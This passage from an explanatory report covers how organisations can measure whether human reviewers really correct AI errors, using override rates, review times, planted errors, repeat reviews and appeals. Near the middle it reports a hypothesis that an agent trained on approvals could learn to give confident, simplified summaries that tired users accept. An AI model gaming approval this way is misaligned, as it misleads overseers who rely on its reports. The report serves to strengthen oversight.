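Suppliers who expect reviewers to catch and report errors have a reason to prevent them. If this deterrence worked perfectly, the AI would make no errors and the reviewers would have none to correct. Their net correction could then be at most zero, even though the prospect of review had prevented every error.

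Improving the system can also lower a reviewer's score. Suppose the reviewer in the example notices that ten of the 50 errors have the same cause, and the developers fix it. With the same detection and false override rates, the reviewer now removes about 19 errors instead of 24 and still adds about 30. Net correction falls from −6 to −11, even though the number of wrong decisions after review also falls, from 56 to 51. An organisation that rewarded net correction would penalise the reviewer for noticing the shared cause, which was the reviewer's most useful contribution.

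*Humans-around-the-loop* (Banks, 2026) takes the objection further and argues that the quality of oversight depends on human relationships. Professionals learn to judge AI systems by talking to colleagues, developers and the people their decisions affect, and an AI that appears certain may discourage them from asking anyone else. This is a good reason not to attribute a detection rate to one reviewer alone, who may have caught an error only because a colleague mentioned a similar one. But Banks wants better relationships so that people can prevent harm more effectively, and checking whether they correct errors is still one way to find out if they do.

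The examples of deterrence and system changes show that net correction is an incomplete measure of oversight. It is better to measure each of the other purposes separately than to broaden net correction to cover everything.

| Purpose | Possible measure |
|---|---|
| Accountability | Share of decisions for which a named person had the power to change the result and can explain it |
| Hearing | Share of people contesting a decision who received reasons from someone who had read the case and could change it |
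| Deterrence | The AI's error rate before review, compared between suppliers who expect checks and those who do not |
| Changes to the system | Share of reported recurring faults that developers fixed, and the AI's error rate afterwards |

The power to change the result matters in the first measure because, as Gaube and colleagues warn, organisations sometimes make reviewers responsible for failures they could not have prevented. According to the summary in the seminar report, Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that reviewers are effective only if they have enough control over the system, understand the relevant parts of the situation and have suitable intentions. They equate this with being morally responsible and having intentions that fit the role. A reviewer who lacks the time or information to catch errors is therefore a poor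 choice to hold accountable for them.

An organisation should not combine these measures with net correction in a single score, because a courteous hearing does not compensate someone for a wrongly refused loan. Some of the other purposes also depend on correction. For example, if a person contests a wrong decision, a prompt, polite explanation of why it will stand is an empty response.

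## What review times and override rates can and cannot show

Reference answers cost money and often arrive late. An organisation without them can use proxies that don't require deciding who was right. Four common ones are the time per review, the override rate, agreement between reviewers and the reasons reviewers write down. All four can expose some reviews done without real scrutiny, but none can establish that a reviewer corrects mistakes.

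### Time per review

In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, two US news organisations, reported on PxDx, a system used by the health insurer Cigna. Cigna had a list of the tests and treatments it accepted for each diagnosis. Software picked out claims that did not match the list, and the company's doctors signed the denials in batches. According to internal documents, the doctors denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The list was much simpler than modern AI, but the doctors had to approve each denial, as many people who review AI decisions do.

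Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to pay for routine screenings faster, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also pointed out that the reviews happened after treatment, so a denial did not stop anyone from getting care. But Alan Muney, the doctor whose team designed the system, told the reporters that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims.

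Policyholders sued, and the case is still in court. They allege in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) that Cigna denied thousands of claims without meaningful medical review. In March 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed part of the lawsuit but let the rest proceed because Cigna's own rules required a doctor to evaluate the need for care, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). Cigna (2025) denies that it broke federal benefits law and that PxDx is an "algorithm". One plaintiff left the case in August 2026 under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), which leaves two. That month both sides proposed a timetable in their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), under which they would argue until March 2027 over whether the case can become a class action. The court has not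 ruled on whether the doctors' reviews were adequate.

The volume of denials is strong evidence even without the 1.2-second figure. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. If that doctor had done nothing else for eight hours every weekday, each claim would have received less than ten seconds. Nobody can open a patient's file, read it and compare it with the policy in that time. Any proper review takes some minimum time, so a shorter recorded time rules one out unless the reviewer did the work before timing began.

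A very short review doesn't prove that the decision was wrong. Muney said the list identified claims that Cigna had a right to deny, and a good list could be accurate for most of them. But doctors who never opened the files could not have caught any claims listed by mistake.

The minimum time is sometimes visible in the data. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, needed a minimum for their survey of software developers, which paid six dollars per valid response. Completion times in one recruitment channel fell into a fast group and a slow group. The researchers discarded the 251 responses that took less than 13 minutes, which was about the point where a response was equally likely to belong to either group. A manager could look for a similar split in a log of review times. However, some of the slower responses were not genuine either. The researchers rejected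 seven of the remaining 210 after inspecting them, including one with an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:".

Long review times prove little, because they can include much besides careful reading. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code by AI agents on GitHub, a site where programmers share projects. The median time from a proposed change to its review rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the second half. The reviewers probably weren't reading for longer, since they were writing fewer comments and the measured time includes any time a change spends waiting in a queue.

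Measuring only the time people spend looking does not fully show how carefully they review. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) reports an eye-tracking study of 32 software practitioners who reviewed code written by people, some of it falsely labelled as written by an AI. The participants looked at the labelled code for up to 60% longer, but the length of their eye movements, which the researchers used to judge thoroughness, hardly changed. The extra time may still have helped, because the code contained deliberate faults and the experiment did not score who found them. The paper also cites a study in which people who looked longer at buggy code found more of the bugs.

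Review time is easy to fake upwards, because a reviewer can open a case and do something else.

### How closely people read AI-written code

Studies of code review disagree on whether people look at AI-written code more or less than at other code. On GitHub, a programmer or an AI agent proposes a change in a "pull request", and someone decides whether to merge it into the project. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular projects had no recorded review, and about 16% had a recorded review that involved a person. People can read a change without leaving a comment, so they may have looked at more of these pull requests than the records show.

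*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) counted only merged changes. It found that the share of agent-written changes without any human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, close to the share for human-written changes. Agent-written changes still merged several times faster and attracted less discussion.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also reports faster merging, but pull requests from four of the five agents received more comments on average than people's did. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code. Time to merge is therefore a poor guide to the depth of review. A change can merge quickly because nobody read it, or because it was small and reviewers dealt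 with it promptly.

Developers' own accounts give some reason to care about how thoroughly people review AI output. Only 25% of the 116 respondents in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) said they thoroughly read every line of AI-written code before running it. Those who said they read more carefully also reported accepting code with hidden bugs less often (a correlation of −0.53). Both answers rely on respondents' memories, and careless readers may also overlook bugs later, so the real relationship could be stronger or weaker.

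### Override rate

The override rate is the share of all AI decisions that a reviewer overrides. It combines the errors the reviewer detects with the correct decisions the reviewer wrongly overrides:

override rate = error rate × detection rate + (1 − error rate) × false override rate

For the reviewer in the earlier example, with an AI error rate of 5%, a detection rate of 60% and a false override rate of 3.2%, this gives:

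5% × 60% + 95% × 3.2% ≈ 6%

Suppose an AI system makes 50 errors in 1,000 decisions, and a reviewer overrides 60 of the decisions, 30 of them wrong and 30 correct. Someone who overrides 6% of cases at random, without reading any of them, has the same override rate but on average catches three errors and overrides 57 correct decisions.

The override rate is more useful as an upper limit, because a reviewer cannot detect more errors than the number of decisions they override. The detection rate is therefore at most the override rate divided by the AI's error rate. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases and the reviewer overrides only 1%, at least four-fifths of the errors went uncorrected. This calculation requires a rough estimate of the AI's error rate, which the organisation has to get from another source.

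A falling override rate is ambiguous too. The table shows three ways the first reviewer's rate could fall from 6% to 4%, with figures per 1,000 decisions.

| What changed | AI errors | Errors missed | Wrong overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (6%) | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| The AI improved | 14 | 6 | 32 |
| The reviewer became less attentive and detects only 19% of errors | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| The reviewer wrongly overrides fewer correct decisions | 50 | 20 | 10 |

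The override rate is 4% in each of the last three rows, but the number of missed errors ranges from 6 to 40.

A low override rate can also result from a reviewer's position in the organisation. The EDPS notes that people may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if it turns out to have been right, or because they feel unqualified to challenge it. Such a reviewer may notice an error and still approve the output. If managers want more overrides, reviewers can add them by changing details that don't matter, such as the wording of a letter.

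### Approving what AI agents do

Override rates now matter in practice for AI agents, which take actions such as running commands or deleting files. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user for permission before it acts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. If the two figures are comparable, the rejection rate more than halved, from 7% to 3%. The agent may have proposed better actions, users may have paid less attention, or the mix of requests may have changed, since users can tell the software to stop asking about some commands.

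Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users approve by reflex, and notes that users reject 39% of the agent's plans. The comparison is suggestive, but users have much more to disagree with in a plan, including matters of taste.

When dangerous actions are rare, the approval rate hardly depends on whether anyone catches them. Suppose one request in 1,000 would do serious damage. A user who caught every dangerous request and also rejected 2.9% of requests for other reasons would approve 97.0%. If the same user caught none of the dangerous requests, the approval rate would be 97.1%, a difference too small for a manager to notice on a dashboard.

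Anthropic also measured detection directly by replacing one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects and may have cared less about the result. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing most manual approvals with an automated check. Even so, the test is much better evidence of inattention than the approval rate.

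A person can also be careful about one kind of review and careless about another. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of the developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. An agent's actions can do harm that never appears in the code, such as exposing a password.

Fewer individual approvals do not always mean less oversight. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic data showing that new users let Claude Code run without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a switch from approving each step to watching and stepping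 in. An override rate based on permission requests would leave out those interruptions.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) are more pessimistic. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, they argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because the design of agents wears people down in several ways. The user has to judge the agent's steps while trying to get a job done. The volume of the agent's output and requests leads to oversight saturation. Over time, the user also gets less practice at the underlying work and becomes worse at recognising mistakes.

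They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train the agent on them, it may learn to produce confident, simplified summaries that tired people accept. The approval rate would then rise even if the agent's actions were no better.

This is a position paper, and its authors infer the risk of this loop from related research. They answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines by arguing that judging a search result is much easier than following a plan while an agent carries it out. The distinction is fair, but some of their evidence for declining skills comes from users' own reports and from studies of tasks such as essay writing, so it is uncertain how much reviewers' skills decline.

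Yu and colleagues tried to determine whether reviewers approve more AI-written changes over time because the AI improves or because they pay less attention. The approval rate of their 400 reviewers rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell during the period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient. Comments per review fell by 22% between the first and last tenths of the reviewers' experience, and the people whose approval rates rose most tended to cut their comments most. Yu and colleagues think declining attention explains this best. But better code would also earn more approvals and need fewer comments, and they acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality.

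### Agreement between reviewers

If two people review the same case and agree, it is tempting to conclude that they are right. But when most cases end in approval, reviewers agree most of the time whatever they do. The table compares three pairs of reviewers who work separately on an AI with a 5% error rate. Cohen's kappa is a common correction for agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

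| Both reviewers | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Detect 60% of errors and wrongly override 3.2% of correct decisions | 92% | 0.27 |
| Override 6% of cases at random | 89% | 0 |
| Approve everything | 100% | Undefined |

The pair who do no work have perfect agreement. Kappa does distinguish the first pair from the second, but it can also be high when two reviewers make the same mistakes. (The first row assumes that one reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the other's.)

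Two reviewers are likely to make the same mistake when both see the AI's answer first. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own view. In the Cigna case, two reviewers agreed on a wrong answer. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, a doctor it insured. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal. An outside doctor then found that the test had been medically necessary, and Cigna paid.

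When two reviewers disagree on a decision that has one right answer and only two options, one of them must be wrong. If they disagree on 10% of such cases, their average error rate is at least 5%. They can't both be nearly always right, but the disagreement rate doesn't show which of them made the mistakes.

Reviewers can fake agreement by talking to each other first or by copying an earlier reviewer's decision. Sometimes there is no second opinion. Agarwal and colleagues found that for 40.1% of agent-written changes, only the developer who had asked the agent to write the code examined it. Whether independent review is more or less common for AI-written code than for human-written code depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as the author.

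### Written reasons

A doctor signed Van Terheyden's first letter from Cigna. The medical reason it gave, that the test was not "medically necessary", was a standard phrase that could have fitted thousands of claims. The same doctor denied about 60,000 claims in one month, and former employees told ProPublica that doctors using the system did not see patient records.

The letter after the appeal gave a more specific reason, which was that van Terheyden's records contained no earlier diagnosis of vitamin D deficiency. This was a poor reason to refuse, because a patient needs the test to get the diagnosis, but anyone who read it could find the flaw. Specific reasons make mistakes easier to find, and a reason that contradicts the file is good evidence that the reviewer did not read the file properly.

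A convincing reason proves much less, because reviewers can decide first and write a justification afterwards, paste in text from an earlier case, or copy the AI's own explanation. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people accept more of an AI's recommendations, whether or not the recommendations were correct. It also warns that a record of human acceptance does not by itself show that the accepted work is correct.

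Changes in how a reviewer writes may give an earlier warning than the override rate. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) uses software to measure how much each reviewer's comments on AI-written code differ in meaning from their earlier ones. The results are consistent with people putting less effort into their comments before they start approving more. Comparing reviewers with their earlier selves avoids penalising those who have always written briefly. But if the AI improves, good reviewers will also have less to write about.

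### Alarms and targets

Managers can still use each proxy to decide what to examine more closely. Mitchell and colleagues suggest combining them, for example, by checking whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or whether review time stays flat as the agent's work gets more complex. They also suggest checking whether a reviewer stops asking for more information when the stakes rise.

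| Alarm | Innocent explanation to check |
|---|---|
| Reviews shorter than anyone could read the case | The reviewer read it before the clock started |
| Far fewer overrides than the AI's known error rate | The reviewer had an unusually easy set of cases |
| Two reviewers who never disagree | Both had simple cases with clear answers |
| The same reason on unrelated cases | The organisation requires standard wording |

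The first alarm is the strongest because it depends on how fast people can read, not on an estimate of the AI's error rate. The others produce more false alarms. Yu and colleagues recommend a second look at long runs of approvals, but a reviewer who normally overrides 6% of cases has about a 5% chance of approving the next 50 in a row, and about a 0.2% chance of approving the next 100. In a team of 20 such reviewers, we would expect about one to approve their next 50 cases even if nothing were wrong. Wu and colleagues had a similar experience with suspicious survey responses, keeping 31 of the 38 they inspected.

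When an alarm is raised, someone should therefore recheck a sample of the reviewer's cases against reference answers, and any effect on pay or promotion should depend on what that check finds. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, that employers could reuse the data to evaluate performance, and that Goodhart's law applies to it.

Setting a target for a warning sign, such as a low override rate, can do more harm than ignoring it. Suppose a reviewer approves everything, and a manager responds by requiring overrides in 5% of cases. The reviewer can comply most easily by overriding one case in 20 at random. If the AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, the random overrides will correct two or three of them and reverse 47 or 48 correct decisions. The number of wrong decisions rises from 50 to about 95, and the override rate no longer gives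 the manager any reason to investigate.

A minimum review time would probably do less damage, because leaving a case open for another minute doesn't change the decision. But it would slow the queue and hide very short review times, which are the clearest sign that a reviewer didn't really examine the case.

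## Planted errors, repeat reviews and appeals as tests of the reviewer

To calculate a detection rate, an organisation needs cases in which it knows the AI was wrong. It can create them by planting errors among a reviewer's real cases, find them by having someone review a sample of closed cases again, or wait for the people affected to appeal. Most of the evidence on planted errors comes from airports, where officers search X-ray images of luggage. Although these officers are not checking an AI, they also look through many harmless cases to find a rare problem.

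### False weapons in real luggage

Threat image projection (TIP) is software that adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. It works in four steps:

1. The software picks a small share of bags, usually 1% to 4%, and places a random item at a random position in the image.
2. The screener, the officer reading the images, either presses a button to report a suspicious item or clears the bag.
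3. The system tells the screener straight away whether there was a fake item, and records a hit or a miss.
4. After a hit, the screener reads the image again without the fake item, because the bag could also contain a real weapon.

A screener's detection rate for planted errors is the share of fake items they find. Under EU rules, screeners who fall below a minimum rate must retrain and pass a test before they read images again. Some airports also reward or penalise screeners for their scores.

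*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) tested whether threat image projection (TIP) scores predict how well airport screeners do in covert tests, in which auditors try to carry prohibited items through the checkpoint. It analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners whose TIP scores were one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the item in a covert test. But screeners found only 79% of the items in the covert tests, a lower share than they found of the planted images. TIP scores are therefore useful for comparing screeners but overstate how many real threats they would catch.

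A screener's score must also be based on enough planted images to be reliable. Reliability, on a scale from 0 to 1, is the share of the variation between screeners' scores that comes from real differences between them rather than chance. A reliability of 0.7 is enough for comparing groups, but Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for an individual.

| Reliability | Images needed per screener, first half-year | Images needed per screener, last half-year |
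|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 |

The numbers doubled because average scores rose and clustered near the top. Screeners may have improved, or they may have learned to recognize the stored images. In the last half-year, 82% of screeners saw too few images for a reliability of 0.8. A company that planted ten errors a month among each reviewer's cases would need about 16 months to reach even the 159 images in the middle row, and by then the reviewer or the AI might have changed.

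The airport's system also could not measure false alarms. It counted how often screeners rejected ordinary bags but not why, and many rejections were for things like oversized bottles. Its scores therefore could not separate skill from a readiness to reject bags. To avoid this problem, an organisation should also plant cases in which it knows the AI is right.

### Realism and recognition

Reviewers who recognise a planted case as a test will get it right without showing any skill. If they recognise a share s of the planted errors and detect the rest at their true rate d, the test will report

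measured detection rate = s + (1 − s) × d

With a true rate of 60%, recognising a fifth of the planted errors raises the score to 68%.

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 TIP images. The screeners found something unrealistic in 34% of them. Some of these images had visible flaws, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. Others showed scenes that made no sense, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of the images of loose items in a tray, but 8% of the images of bags.

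*Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), by the same researchers, measured how much the flaws help by having 83 other screeners search the same images. The screeners found fake items more easily when the items lay at an odd angle to everything around them, but removing that flaw would raise the airport's miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Excluding images with simple, uncluttered contents lowered the detection rate by about 10 percentage points, so easy hiding places inflated the screeners' results far more than poor image editing did.

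Someone who plants errors to test the people reviewing an AI's work could unintentionally make the test too easy. An extra zero in a loan applicant's income may look genuine and still be much easier to catch than the AI's usual errors. Reusing errors that the AI really made is better, but even these will be somewhat too easy on average, because they are the ones that somebody found.

### When errors are rare

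Planting errors also changes how often a reviewer meets one, and people miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it seldom appears. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner demonstrated it in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), where volunteers looked for tools in images made to resemble luggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, which reports these figures, lists later studies that found the effect in searches for road hazards, skin lesions and signs of cancer in mammograms.

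*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) provides the best evidence from real work. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 100 old mammograms, half of which showed a cancer, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a US hospital. Each scan went to one radiologist. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the scans in the workload showed cancer, up from about 0.3%. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 scans in a single laboratory session, where the share with cancer was 50%.

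| | Clinic (about 1% cancers) | Laboratory (50% cancers) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy scans reported as abnormal | 20% | 27% |

In the clinic, the radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers, and all six laboratory readers found seven of those 15. The laboratory also differed from the clinic in that the readers knew they were in a study and that no patient was waiting. Evans and colleagues plausibly argue that this should have made them less careful. The difference in false alarms could be due to chance.

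*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets (their sensitivity) did not reliably change. The average shift in reluctance is probably an overestimate, because small studies reported the largest shifts, which can happen when studies with weaker results go unpublished. The shift was also larger when people learned after every case whether they had been right, and nearly all of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find.

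The effect does not appear in every task. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy. Explanations for the effect also differ. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* mentions that people can get used to answering "absent" and answer too quickly, while Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most of the misses to people thinking about something else.

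### How planting can flatter a reviewer

If an AI gets 200 of 10,000 decisions wrong, or 2%, adding 200 cases with planted errors nearly doubles the error rate reviewers see, to 3.9%. If the AI gets only 10 wrong, the same 200 cases multiply the rate by about 20, from 0.1% to 2.1%. Planted errors therefore distort the rate most where real errors are rarest, which is also where an organisation most needs planted ones.

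The reviewer in the earlier example detected 60% of errors with a response bias of 0.8. If frequent planted errors lowered the bias to 0.4, the same reviewer would detect 74% of errors but would also wrongly override 69 of 950 correct decisions, up from 30. A manager who counted only the planted errors would see the improvement in detection but miss the increase in wrong overrides.

The 74% could be misleading if the planting stops after an audit, because the alertness it measures will probably fade, though this may take a while. Airport officers who had been through a period with many threats stayed better at finding them after threats became rare again, according to Hopkin in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*. If the planting continues, reviewers may stay more alert, in which case the planted errors improve oversight as well as measuring it.

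Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, found that this benefit did not extend to targets different from the planted ones. Students searched for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the ordinary displays. Adding 50 displays with a planted T to 250 ordinary ones helped the students find more of the ordinary Ts. In a second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When every planted target was the same letter, they did not get better at finding the other one.

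Letters on a screen are much simpler than loan files or medical reports, so planted errors may have broader effects in real reviews. But the result is a reason to worry about new kinds of AI error. Reviewers who regularly see planted arithmetic mistakes could become good at catching them but still miss an invented legal citation. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a similar pattern in a game where people searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

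The evidence on whether planted errors increase false alarms is mixed. False alarms did not increase in the experiments by Becker and colleagues, where they were already very rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites earlier work in which bursts of common targets, with feedback, helped people find rare ones but also led to more false alarms. Planting errors also may not be the best way to improve detection. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

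### Keeping planted cases from doing harm

A planted error must never take real effect. In the mammogram study, the researchers gave the old scans fictitious names and record numbers and blocked any official report on them. Radiologists learned that a case was a test only when they tried to file a final abnormal report on it. All had agreed beforehand to take part, and none reported recognising a planted scan while working. Evans and colleagues found the process laborious but think hospitals could make it a routine quality check.

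An organisation can plant an error either by altering the AI's decision in a real case or by adding an invented case. Anthropic used the first method when it replaced one of its programming agent's requests in each session with a dangerous command. The first method gives a realistic case at little cost, but needs several safeguards:

1. The software holds the altered decision so that it cannot take effect, whatever the reviewer answers.
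2. Once the reviewer has answered, the software restores the AI's original decision.
3. The reviewer learns that the case was a test, and someone reviews the original decision as usual.

The third step corresponds to the airport screener's second look at the bag. Without this step, a real case that the organisation used as a test would go unreviewed.

Invented cases avoid these risks because they involve no real applicant or patient, but they take longer to prepare and add to the reviewer's workload. They are the only sensible choice when reviewers advise a machine that is already moving. A company should not send a false question about a school bus to an agent who may be needed for a real one, but it could use recorded scenes at quiet times.

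### Judging closed cases again

A blind repeat review uses the errors that the AI really made, at the rate at which it made them. Someone judges closed cases afresh without seeing the first answer:

1. Draw a random sample from all the cases that the reviewer closed, including those where the reviewer accepted the AI's decision.
2. Hide the AI's decision, the reviewer's answer and any notes that reveal either.
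3. Have a second person decide each case from the original evidence.
4. Where the answers differ, have an expert or a panel settle the reference answer.
5. Count how many of the AI's errors the first reviewer overrode, and how many correct decisions.

Rechecking cases where the reviewer accepted the AI's output is essential because they include every error the reviewer missed. An organisation that rechecks only overrides can learn how many were justified, but nothing about missed errors.

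The method's main weakness is that it needs many cases. If the AI is wrong in 2% of cases, a sample of 500 will contain about 10 errors. If the reviewer caught six of them, the best estimate of the detection rate is 60%. But the 95% interval, calculated so that it would contain the true rate in at least 95% of such samples, runs from 26% to 88%, so the reviewer could be missing anywhere from about one-eighth to three-quarters of the errors.

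| Cases rechecked | AI errors among them | Caught by the reviewer | 95% interval for the detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | 6 | 26% to 88% |
| 2,500 | 50 | 30 | 45% to 74% |
| 5,000 | 100 | 60 | 50% to 70% |
| 10,000 | 200 | 120 | 53% to 67% |

With 200 planted errors, an organisation could estimate a detection rate of 60% to within about 7 percentage points, as the last row shows. At seven minutes a case, reviewing them would take about 23 hours, whereas rechecking 10,000 closed cases would take nearly 1,170. These intervals cover only chance variation. They do not account for the possibility that planted errors are easier to catch than real ones, and planting more would not fix that. If the 200 are split among 20 reviewers, each gets ten, and the individual scores are as imprecise as the estimate in the first row.

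Repeat review is much better at measuring false overrides, because most decisions are correct, about 490 in the same sample of 500. If the reviewer wrongly overrode 16 of those, the false override rate is 3.3%, with an interval of roughly 2% to 5%. A few hundred rechecked cases can therefore show whether a reviewer overrides many correct decisions, even if they are too few to measure how many errors the reviewer catches.

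The second person can also miss errors. Suppose the AI made ten errors, the first reviewer caught six, and the second person notices only three of the other four. The organisation will count nine errors and report a detection rate of 67% instead of 60%. The prevalence effect makes this more likely if the second person's task is to look for rare mistakes in the AI's work. It helps if the second person decides each case from scratch, because they then have a question to answer every time. This helps less in cancer screening, because tumours are also rare.

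Unlike planted errors, repeat reviews uncover mistakes that affect real people. An organisation that finds a wrongly refused loan in its sample should count the error and reopen the case.

### Sampling risky cases more heavily

An organisation that can recheck 500 of its 10,000 closed cases will tend to find more errors if it picks more of the cases likely to contain them, such as those where the AI's reported confidence was low. It then needs to reweight the results, because the sample no longer resembles the whole caseload.

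| | Risky cases | Other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Closed cases | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Rechecked | 250 | 250 |
| Closed cases that each rechecked case represents | 4 | 36 |
| AI errors found | 40 | 1 |
| Errors the reviewer had caught | 28 | 0 |

The sample contains 41 errors, about four times as many as a simple random sample would at an error rate of 2%. The reviewer caught 28 of them, or 68%, but that figure gives too much weight to the risky cases. Multiplying each error by the number of cases it represents gives

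detection rate = (28 × 4 + 0 × 36) ÷ (40 × 4 + 1 × 36) = 112 ÷ 196 ≈ 57%

If the reviewer had caught the single error among the other cases, the estimate would have been 148 ÷ 196, or 76%. That one case moves the estimate by almost 20 points because it represents 36 cases. The method works well when most errors are in the risky group, and badly when the AI is often confidently wrong. An organisation should always include some cases from the other group, because otherwise it could not discover such errors.

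Riz à Porta and colleagues used the same technique for their luggage images. Screeners at the airport missed only 12% of fake items, so the researchers made missed items 25% of their sample to have enough to study. They corrected for this when they calculated how common unrealistic images were.

### What appeals reveal

Appeals provide evidence without sampling, because the people affected choose the cases. Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance that older and disabled Americans can choose in place of the government's Medicare coverage. For some treatments, a doctor must get the insurer's approval in advance. According to KFF, a US health policy research organisation, insurers fully or partly denied about 4.1 million such requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the appealed denials.

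The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to let users contest decisions to remove or restrict content. According to the European Commission, users have contested about 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems since 2024, and platforms reversed about 50 million of them (30%). Users can also take a dispute to an independent settlement body. In the first half of 2025, these bodies overturned just over half of the decisions in the cases they closed about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

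Neither set of figures isolates AI. The insurance figures cover all denials, whether or not software played a part, and platforms use both software and people to moderate content.

An 80% overturn rate covers only the denials that people appeal, so it does not measure how often insurers wrongly deny requests. Suppose an organisation issues 1,000 denials, people appeal 100, and the organisation overturns 80. Nobody has checked the other 900, so the share of denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 8% (80 of 1,000), if all 900 were right, to 98% (980 of 1,000), if all 900 were wrong.

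lowest possible share = 80 ÷ 1,000 = 8%

highest possible share = (80 + 900) ÷ 1,000 = 98%

The Medicare Advantage figures give almost the same range, from about 9% to 98%. The true figure is probably not near either end. People with a strong case have more reason to appeal, which suggests that denials without an appeal are more often correct than those that are appealed. But many people with a strong case never appeal, because they are too ill, don't know that they can, or pay for the treatment themselves.

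Even this range assumes that every appeal reaches the right result. An insurer may overturn a denial because the doctor sent a document missing from the original request, in which case the first reviewer may have judged the available evidence correctly. A reviewer can also uphold a mistake on appeal, as the second Cigna doctor did with Nick van Terheyden's vitamin D test.

Reversal rates are a poor guide to trends for a related reason. If the organisation makes appealing easier, people with weaker cases will appeal. Suppose there are now 200 appeals and the organisation overturns 120. The reversal rate has dropped from 80% to 60%, although the reviewers are making the same decisions as before. The difference between platforms and insurers could have a similar cause, since contesting a deleted post usually takes much less effort than contesting a medical decision.

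A small repeat review narrows the range considerably. Suppose the organisation rechecks a random 100 of the 900 denials without an appeal and finds that 10 were wrong. That suggests about 90 wrong denials among the 900. Adding the 80 already overturned on appeal gives 170 among all 1,000, or 17%. The 95% interval is about 12% to 24%, compared with a possible range of 8% to 98% from appeals alone. The recheck doesn't cover wrong approvals, which hardly anyone appeals, and the organisation would need the AI's original decisions to work out how many errors reviewers had caught.

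### Cost, bias and delay

| | Planted errors | Blind repeat review | Appeals |
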